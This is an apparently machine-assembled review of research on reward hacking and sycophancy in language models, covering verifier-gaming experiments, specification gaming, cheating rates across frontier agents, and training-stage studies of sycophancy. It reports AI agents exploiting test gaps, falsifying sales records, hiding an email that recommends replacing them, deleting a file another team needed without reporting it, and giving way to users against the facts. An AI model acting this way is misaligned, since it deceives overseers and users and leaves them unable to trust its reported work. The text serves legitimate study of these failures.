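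When a checker grades the work, the easiest way to pass may be to do the task. A strong programmer gains little by hard-coding the expected outputs of an easy function, since the real solution takes only a few lines. The incentive to exploit the tests is stronger when honest attempts rarely succeed or the tests miss many wrong solutions. If the starting model in the coding example had solved 1% of the problems and exploited the tests in 3%, training would have left it with three exploits for every solution.

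The fourth premise is therefore true only if raters favour agreement on the prompts in question and the checker passes some wrong answers that the model already produces, or can easily learn to produce, at a useful rate.

### Deriving both failures from one model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI and derives sycophancy and other kinds of reward hacking from the same equations. The AI model divides a fixed amount of effort among the many qualities of an answer, such as accuracy and how much it pleases the user. Each further unit of effort on a quality improves it less than the last.

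Let $w_i$ be how much quality $i$ is worth to the developer and $r_i$ how much the reward counts it. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward, as opposed to the developer's own goal, drives the model's behaviour. The model acts as if a measured quality had the weight $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$, and an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Dividing by the true weight gives Wang and Huang's distortion index:

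$$D_i=\lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda),$$

where the first term is zero for an unmeasured quality. They predict sycophancy when raters struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, because the reward then counts pleasing the user for more than it is worth.

They claim that, if effort is equally productive for every quality, a quality with a higher $D$ gets more effort, and that it gets too much whenever $D$ is above 1. Neither claim holds in general. As a counterexample, let $\lambda=0.5$ and suppose each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. Effort is then proportional to the square of the weight the model acts on.

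| Quality | True weight | Reward weight | $D$ | Best share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% | 47% |
| Pleasing the user | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 17% | 47% |
| An unmeasured quality | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 17% | 5% |

The index is twice as high for pleasing as for accuracy, yet both get the same effort. Wang and Huang's proof treats the true weights as equal, and $D$ does rank effort when they are equal. When the weights differ, $D$ in this example instead ranks the percentage by which each quality's effort is above or below its best level.

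The threshold of 1 is wrong as well. Effort is limited, so what the model withholds from unmeasured qualities goes to the measured ones. Let $\mu$ be the value of a little more total effort under the weights the model acts on, and $\mu_{\text{best}}$ its value under the true weights. A quality gets too much effort when

$$D_i>\frac{\mu}{\mu_{\text{best}}},$$

and the ratio in the example is about 0.89. Now change the reward weights to 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for pleasing. Accuracy has a $D$ of 0.95, so Wang and Huang's rule says that it gets too little effort. It actually gets 74%, compared with 67% at the optimum.

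Wang and Huang's main result still holds. Unmeasured qualities share the lowest index and never get more than their best level of effort. The prediction about sycophancy also holds, because the quality with the highest index always gets at least its best level, whether or not that index is above 1. The errors matter mainly to a developer who wants to use $D$, as Wang and Huang suggest, to forecast before release which qualities a model will overdo.

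The index also leaves out some of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Wang and Huang assume that every quality has some value to the developer. That holds for pleasing users, but rewriting a test so that broken code passes has no value, so calculating its $D$ would mean dividing by zero. Their model is therefore better suited to explaining neglect than padding or falsification.

The model puts sycophancy and reward hacking in one framework, but it doesn't contradict the matching division, because the training method determines the reward weights. Pleasing the user carries some weight with raters, while only passing counts in a set of unit tests, so the same theory can produce a different characteristic failure under each method. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival economic account that depends less on the reward. In that account, sycophancy persists because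 the AI model's simplified picture of its feedback cannot separate approval from accuracy.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as developers give models more tools, because tools can interact. With 10 tools there are 45 pairs, so counting one quality for each tool and each pair gives 55 qualities to evaluate. With 100 tools there are 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. But these percentages don't measure how much each quality matters. If most interactions hardly matter, a developer could leave nearly all of them unchecked and lose little.

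They also conjecture that models game evaluations differently as they become more capable. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the model moves effort from unmeasured qualities to measured ones but leaves the evaluation alone. Above some level of capability, it enters a Campbell regime, in which it also spends effort making its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing answers too complicated for the evaluator to follow. In that regime, a more capable model might serve the developer worse. They offer only a partial analysis, not a proof.

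The conjecture separates the Goodhart and Campbell regimes by level of capability, not by type of training. The regimes therefore don't correspond to checkers and human raters, although confusing an evaluator seems close to courting one. A model could write code too tangled for any test suite to cover, and a fairly weak model can flatter. The names also fit the history only loosely, because Campbell blamed corrupted indicators on how heavily a society relies on them rather than on how clever the people being measured are.

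### What the matching division predicts

A strong version of the hypothesis is that each kind of training causes only its matching failure. The workplace evidence gives little reason to expect this. The weaker version, that each kind of training increases its matching failure more than the other failure, is still falsifiable.

| Comparison | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
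| One starting model, trained either on preferences or against a checker | Preferences add more sycophancy, and the checker adds more exploitation of checks | Both add the same mixture, or the reverse |
| A model before and after each stage of training | Sycophancy rises mostly when preferences supply the reward | Most of it is there earlier, or it rises as much during training against checkers |
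| Raters who favour agreement, or raters who favour corrections | Sycophancy rises with the former and falls with the latter | It rises equally with both |
| Raters who judge answers to their own prompts, or to other people's | More sycophancy when they judge their own | No difference |
| A leaky checker, or the same checker with its gaps closed | Closing the gaps reduces exploitation but has little effect on sycophancy | Exploitation stays the same, or sycophancy falls just as much |
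| An AI judge with a loose rubric, or with a detailed one | More courting of the judge with the loose one, more exploitation of the wording with the detailed one | The level of detail makes no difference |

Comparing two versions of a single starting model, each trained differently, is the most informative test because it holds pretraining habits constant. Comparing raters' own prompts with other people's prompts tests the narrower idea that raters reward their own opinions. A null result would count against that idea, but raters might still reward agreement because it seems kind.

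Exploitation is harder to measure than sycophancy. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of a training run against a checker, however detailed, cannot show whether any of the passing answers are wrong, because the record would look the same if they were all correct. A fair test therefore needs audits that use information the checker lacks. It also needs a clear definition of the behaviour being counted. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes behaviour reinforced by a flawed reward during training from cheating on a task set in a user's prompt. A model might cheat on a user's tests because it imitates programmers who do so, even if no checker ever rewarded it for cheating.

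Rubrics and mixed rewards also test the matching division. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that models trained on rubrics learned to meet only part of a compound criterion, which looks like exploiting a check even though an evaluator has to interpret the rubric. A reader's comment on *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* proposes looking at tasks that both a program and a judge have to approve. If the two kinds of training teach separate habits, failures on these tasks should be a mixture of obvious exploits and persuasion without substance. But the program should reject persuasion with no working result, and the judge should reject crude exploits. The remaining failures may be work that passes every test and reads well but does not do what the user needed, which neither half of the matching division describes.

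## Evidence from AI models trained against automated checkers

Researchers can test whether a gap in a checker causes exploitation by training two copies of a model against checkers that differ only in whether they have the gap. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, including their cars and whether they go east or west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, for example that trains with a red car go east.

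The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker usually tests only whether the answer gives every train in the puzzle the right direction. A plain list of the eastbound trains passes that test without containing any rule. To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues score each answer again after renaming all the trains and cars but keeping their colours and other features. A real rule still works because it mentions only features, while a list fails because it uses the old names. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The supervised retest in Chicago similarly separated real learning from forged answers by whether the results held up on a second test.

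Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to models with different kinds of training.

| Model | Verifiable-reward training? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest quarter solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
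| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes, extended | 13 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | No | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other chat models | Presumably not | 0 | 0–14% |

Only models with verifiable-reward training took shortcuts, but not all of them did. Both of the first Olmo 3 models had this training and never took a shortcut. Olmo 3.1, which had more of it, took shortcuts on 13 puzzles. Helff and colleagues had to guess how the GPT models were trained. GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort and 83 at high effort, so whether a model takes shortcuts also depends on how long it works on a problem. The Ministral models are a useful comparison because Helff and colleagues list them as having had reinforcement learning with an AI judge but not with a checker. However, about half of their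 answers were not valid logic.

More than nine in ten shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles, where honest attempts often fail. Some of the lists looked like rules, which Helff and colleagues interpret as a sign of pressure to conceal the exploit. But the puzzle asks for a rule, so a list that looks like one also follows the instructions more closely, which could explain the form without concealment.

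The training runs are stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues started with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from before its reinforcement learning stage and trained two copies on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward for getting the directions right (the lax check), and the other for answers that still worked after the renaming (the strict check). The first copy scored about the same on both checks for about 250 steps. After that, its lax score kept rising while its strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy never developed a gap.

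A gap in the checker can therefore produce the behaviour, and closing the gap can prevent it. Both copies were trained with verifiable rewards, so the difference between them points to the gap as the cause, not this kind of training as such. The experiment consisted of one run with each checker, on one narrow family of puzzles.

### Before and after reasoning training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for a broader effect. They define specification gaming as an action that scores well but that neither the developers nor the users intended, which covers more than exploiting an automated checker. They compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning against checkers on mathematics and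 coding problems.

The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the three coding settings, roughly a quadrupling, and 43% in the other five. These are relative changes, so a rise from 1% to 4% counts the same as a rise from 10% to 40%.

In two of the coding settings, one test expects a wrong output, so a program can pass every test only by producing that output. In the third, an agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. An agent that makes something up still gets full marks, because the task is graded by a loose check on the format.

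The non-coding settings are more revealing because several of them blur the distinction between gaming a metric and courting an evaluator. In one, a customer service agent is told to end every conversation by sending the customer a rating link. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was hostile than when the customer was friendly. An agent that does this raises its customer rating without changing any customer's opinion, by selecting who rates it, much as job-training centres could enrol the people most likely to do well.

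Another agent records sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid sales will not be enough to meet its quota. It can meet the quota only by logging sales that should not count, such as a colleague's. Human salespeople under similar pressure have moved real orders from one quarter to another, but this agent would be falsifying the record if it logged those sales.

In another setting, an email assistant sorts messages into those its user should read and those to ignore. In one message, a colleague recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The assistant games the setting if it hides this message more often than a similar message about replacing a different product. This would keep information from the person who decides whether to keep using the assistant, which is what economists call an influence activity. In a multiple-choice setting, the model learns that the grader will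 give the most points to a particular wrong answer. A model that picks that answer behaves like the yes-man who reports what his manager expects.

Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose in seven of the eight settings, so it rose in at least two of the three that depend on what an evaluator sees or prefers: the rating link, the hidden email and the grader's favourite answer. This counts against a strict version of the matching division, although the weaker version predicts the much larger rise in coding.

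The comparison has several confounds. Some of the later models were also trained by reinforcement learning with reward models, and the second Olmo model was also trained with DPO, so preference training may account for part of the increase. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat, so part of the rise may reflect greater skill. The first Olmo model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning, which may be why the Olmo pair showed the smallest rise. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cannot tell whether training rewarded exploits that then spread to new settings or taught a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

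*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, that they could do honestly or by taking a shortcut. It compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, did so in 13.9%, and the gap was similar in all four kinds of task. Because the two models' training also differed in other ways, Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean test of reinforcement learning.

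Thaman also made each task harder without adding new ways to cheat. Exploitation rose in all 13 models he tested, from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero and from zero to between 1% and 2% for two Claude models. This fits the idea that exploits become attractive when honest attempts rarely succeed. When he protected the grading files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploitation rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task completion rates barely changed.

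### Wrong programs that earned reward but did not spread

A checker can also reward bad work without making it more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with a widely used set of short programming problems. Each problem has only about three tests, and a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and how to judge them before seeing the results.

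He trained a small coding model on 250 problems, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing about 100 extra tests per problem. He did five runs of each, with everything else the same. About 15% of the programs that earned reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. On inspection, nearly half of these were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

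The original tests therefore overstated how well the model was doing. Models trained on them collected about 8 percentage points more reward than models trained on the extra tests, but the two groups' scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 points. Zhang could rule out a difference larger than about 0.75 points.

The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. It should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the tests. The untrained model also made the same mistakes. On nine of the 11 problems Zhang examined where wrong programs kept earning reward, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's wrong programs that passed the tests as among the trained model's. By sampling programs from the untrained model, he could predict quite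 accurately on which problems wrong answers would earn reward. He concludes that the tests selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. An employer in this position would overpay for defective work but would not get more of it than before.

Two other small models showed the same pattern. Runs twice as long showed no growth either, though for one model the test would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. All three models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the problems could be solved in a few lines of code. The result does not rule out learned exploitation in larger models working on longer tasks, because they have more ways to find a trick.

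### When an exploit spreads during training

Wrong programs stayed about as common as before in Zhang's experiment, while the lists became dominant in Helff and colleagues' experiment. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that such results may depend on how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one.

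In the version closest to ordinary training, the wrong answers' share of accepted answers fell by about 10 percentage points when each error worked on only one problem, but rose by about 66 points when a single error worked on every problem.

The difference arises because one network answers all the problems. When a problem accepts a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely on other problems too, and when a problem rejects it, training makes it less likely on the others. Let $u$ be the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ the share of all attempts that currently pass. In a simplified version of the model, this shared effect makes the wrong answer gain on the right one when

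$$u>\bar V.$$

If the network passes 40% of the time, a trick that works on every problem will spread, while one that works on 2% of them will become less common. A trick that works on half the problems can spread at first and then decline as the pass rate rises. Li and colleagues warn that other influences on training are about as strong, so the condition indicates a direction but does not predict where training will end up. When they gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared an error no longer mattered.

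Zhang's tests accepted different wrong programs on different problems, whereas listing the trains works on every puzzle. Li and colleagues' explanation fits this contrast, but they have not tested it on a real language model. Their network can share an answer across problems only if the answer is identical, and the lists of trains differ from puzzle to puzzle even though the method is the same.

In the toy model, removing the one error that every problem shared left the network more accurate than removing an equal number of scattered errors. The difference was 8 percentage points at one training speed and 38 at another. A developer who only counted the checker's mistakes would have rated the two repairs as equally good.

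### How widely current models differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

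Reinforcement learning is now standard at the leading developers, so its use cannot by itself explain a range this wide. Google's models alone run from 8.0% to 62.8%. Some developers' checkers may have more gaps than others, and some developers may do more to train cheating away afterwards. Gray Swan's figures cover finished models, not the effect of each training stage, so they cannot separate these explanations.

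They also cover more than exploiting checkers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with a scorer, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, which had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent did free up space, so this was closer to padding a metric than to falsifying one.

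*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked for cheating on cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a good deal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11 to 14% for three OpenAI models and 9% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. OpenAI's models look better than Anthropic's in Gray Swan's tests but slightly worse in these, though Gray Swan and AISI tested different versions.

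Rates also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks.

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told one of OpenAI's Astra models that he was testing its ability to play chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 games. When he added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. But clearer instructions do not always work. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly told models not to use the exploit in each setting, gaming nearly vanished in the sales setting but fell only modestly in the two settings with a faulty test.

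An agent's behavior can depend as much on what it sees other agents do as on its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six leading models, telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed. The models were not trained further between the two situations, so a high rate of cheating in use does not by itself show that a checker rewarded cheating during training.

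### How far the prediction about checkers holds

Training against a checker makes the model exploit it more when the checker has a gap, the model can find the gap, and the same trick works on many tasks. This claim is narrower than saying that such training produces reward hacking. It is also what one would expect from Baker's economic model, in which the loss from rewarding a metric depends on what that metric counts.

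The evidence on whether checkers add more exploitation than preferences do is weaker. None of these studies trained one copy of a model on preferences and another against a checker. The before-and-after pairs come closest to testing what reasoning training adds, but several mix the two kinds of reward. Exploitation rose much more in coding than elsewhere, which suggests that it grows most on the kinds of task where checkers supply the reward. But the rating links and hidden emails show that after this training models can also game tasks that a program can't mark, and sycophancy also rose after Olmo 3's verifiable-reward stage.

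## Evidence on where sycophancy in AI models comes from

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like agreement and developers train models to produce what people like. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the best early evidence for this explanation. It tested five chat assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4, and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

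Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined what such feedback rewards. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Being truthful also helped, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

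"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to other people's prompts without internet access, so persuasive arguments for falsehoods probably misled them.

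Training on these judgements had mixed effects. Biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the same reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, repetition of mistakes and agreement with wrong answers fell. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues therefore attributed sycophancy only partly to human preferences.

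### Making wrong answers convincing

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after the models were trained, although the answers were barely more accurate. When a model got a passage question wrong both before and after training, the share of judges who accepted its answer rose from less than half to at least 65%. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

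The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests the judges wrote. The models didn't need to know the judges' opinions to do any of this, so it was closer to slanting information than to sycophancy.

The programming result also does not fit well with the idea that models learn to court evaluators from training on preferences. No person or reward model scored the programs during training. The model earned reward when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because their human judges relied on similar ones, and training on them taught the model to get past those judges.

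In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the three experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They admit that their own evidence is not comprehensive, but until somebody repeats the other two experiments, the original study is weak evidence that human approval causes sycophancy.

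### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the user trial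 could hardly have exposed it, because the trial measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

This episode is the closest AI counterpart to an employee courting his own supervisor, because the person who asked the question also rated the answer. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the thumbs ratings. Its account also implies that a different reward had been restraining sycophancy, so what matters is which judgements a developer rewards and how heavily.

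### Following three models through training

Researchers need a model's intermediate versions to see when sycophancy appears, but few developers release them. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on each version of models from three families whose developers do release them, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after increasingly forceful rebuttals. In the second, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question in politics, philosophy or AI research. In the third, a user asks for personal advice, and the test measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

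| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
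| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Siding with the user in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The four increases averaged 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine comparisons was only 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers, had a much larger effect on opinions and advice.

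The final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through verifiable-reward training. Sycophancy rose at that stage in five of six comparisons. The largest rise by far was in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, which went from 81.8% to 93.5%. Across the six comparisons, sycophancy rose by an average of 2.9 points at this stage and 1.7 points at the preference stage, whereas the matching division predicts a larger rise at the preference stage.

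Without the single large rise, that 2.9-point average would be 1.1. The Olmo team's reinforcement learning also used an AI judge for general chat, so the rise may not have come from checkers. But this model clearly didn't learn most of its agreement with opinions in the preference stage.

Yang and colleagues stress that the models already had at least 85% of their final scores after supervised fine-tuning. For opinions, this figure understates the effect of the later stages, because a model that chose sides at random would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, Olmo 3 had only 68% of its final tendency to agree after supervised fine-tuning.

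To find which data taught the models to agree, researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreement and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. Preference data and fine-tuning data scored about the same per example in two of the three model families. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from fine-tuning. These results suggest that fine-tuning data contributed more, though preference data may also have played a part, since its preferred answers showed the pattern more than its rejected ones.

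Other AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been trained on preferences. Human approval may therefore have shaped the open models indirectly, much as a new employee can learn deference from colleagues before meeting the boss. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the training of the models that wrote the data is not public.

### Sycophancy from pairs of harmless answers

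Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training on Olmo 3. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with a short challenge such as "That's wrong! Try again." After supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. That rose to 32% after preference training with DPO and stayed about the same after verifiable-reward training.

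This looks like the predicted result, but there was no human rater to please. For nearly half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the Olmo team treated answers from a large model (Qwen3-32B) as better than answers from a much smaller one (Qwen3-0.6B), as it had for its reasoning models. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those of 23 models.

The preferred answers were also no more sycophantic than the rejected ones. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in none of those did the model give way when it was right. If the model had learned directly from these labels how much to agree with users, it should have become more willing to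 correct them.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the contrast between the two models that wrote the answers. Training on pairs implicitly rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If model $C$ writes all the preferred answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is, up to a constant factor,

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

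where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the chances that each model would write answer $y$. An answer that both would write equally often earns nothing, while one that $C$ is three times as likely to write earns about 1.1. The reward therefore favours $C$'s habits over $R$'s in general, including habits that never appear in the pairs. On Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen3-32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

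To test this account, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two models in a pair gave way explained 76% of the variation in the results. When trained only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the model gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%, below the 12% before preference training.

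The comparison between answers mattered more than the preferred answers themselves. A model trained to imitate the preferred answers showed less than half the increase that DPO caused, while six other methods that learn from comparisons caused at least as large an increase as DPO. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged as suspicious, with little effect. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to produce the full increase.

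Preference training caused sycophancy in this experiment, but not because an evaluator rewarded it. Similarly, a firm might promote anyone who resembles its best employee more than its worst. If the best employee happens to defer to customers, the firm ends up with deferential staff even though nobody there values deference.

### Deferring to a claim and giving way to an objection

An answer may stay the same because a suggestion had little influence or because the model was very sure to begin with. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates the two. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to its own answer on a multiple-choice question, and $p(x)$ the probability of the wrong answer that a user suggests. The model's lead is

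$$\text{gap}=\ln p(a)-\ln p(x),$$

and the "push" of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces the gap. The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 20%, a gap of 0.9 in log-odds. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 1.5 changes its answer. After further training, the same model gives the two answers 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. A suggestion now shifts the log-odds by 3, twice as much as before, but the answer stays the same. By a test that counts changed answers, the model would appear less sycophantic after training.

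The study measured both quantities in 13 versions of 7-to-8-billion-parameter models from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known to be unreliable. Across ten such comparisons, base models and the finished models trained from them agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of this deference did not depend on trust. Later training multiplied the models' leads by roughly two to twenty but mostly preserved their ranking of sources.

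Models' tendency to back down when challenged followed a different pattern. The user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models that could hold such a conversation mostly kept their answers. Fully trained models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then weakened it in Tülu 3, while in Olmo 2 it grew at every stage.

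When the user instead named a wrong answer, Olmo 2 switched to it on every question where it had been most certain. A rational yes-man, like the engineer who shifts his estimate toward his manager's, would still give some weight to his own analysis, and more weight the more precise it was. If a model switches regardless of how certain it was, its own evidence no longer affects its answer.

### Why the measurements disagree

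Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than finished models did, while the study of gaps and pushes found that base models rarely abandoned them. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' rebuttals included arguments and citations, whereas the other study's "Are you sure?" gives no reason to change. Base models that treat any claim in the text as evidence could change an answer in response to an argument but keep it when an objection contains none. Base models are also bad at conversation and often produce malformed replies, which makes their scores less reliable.

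The strength of the challenge may also explain the different results for Olmo 3's preference stage. Before that stage, Yang and colleagues' rebuttals already overturned 60% of correct answers, which left less room for an increase than the 12% starting rate in Blank and colleagues' test. To detect a change in sycophancy, developers need challenges strong enough to sway the model but not so strong that they usually succeed.

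The three studies agree that preference training slightly reduced Tülu 3's tendency to give way. Blank and colleagues then replaced its preference data with answers from the two Qwen models and trained it again from the same starting point with the same method. This time sycophancy more than doubled, so the difference came from the data.

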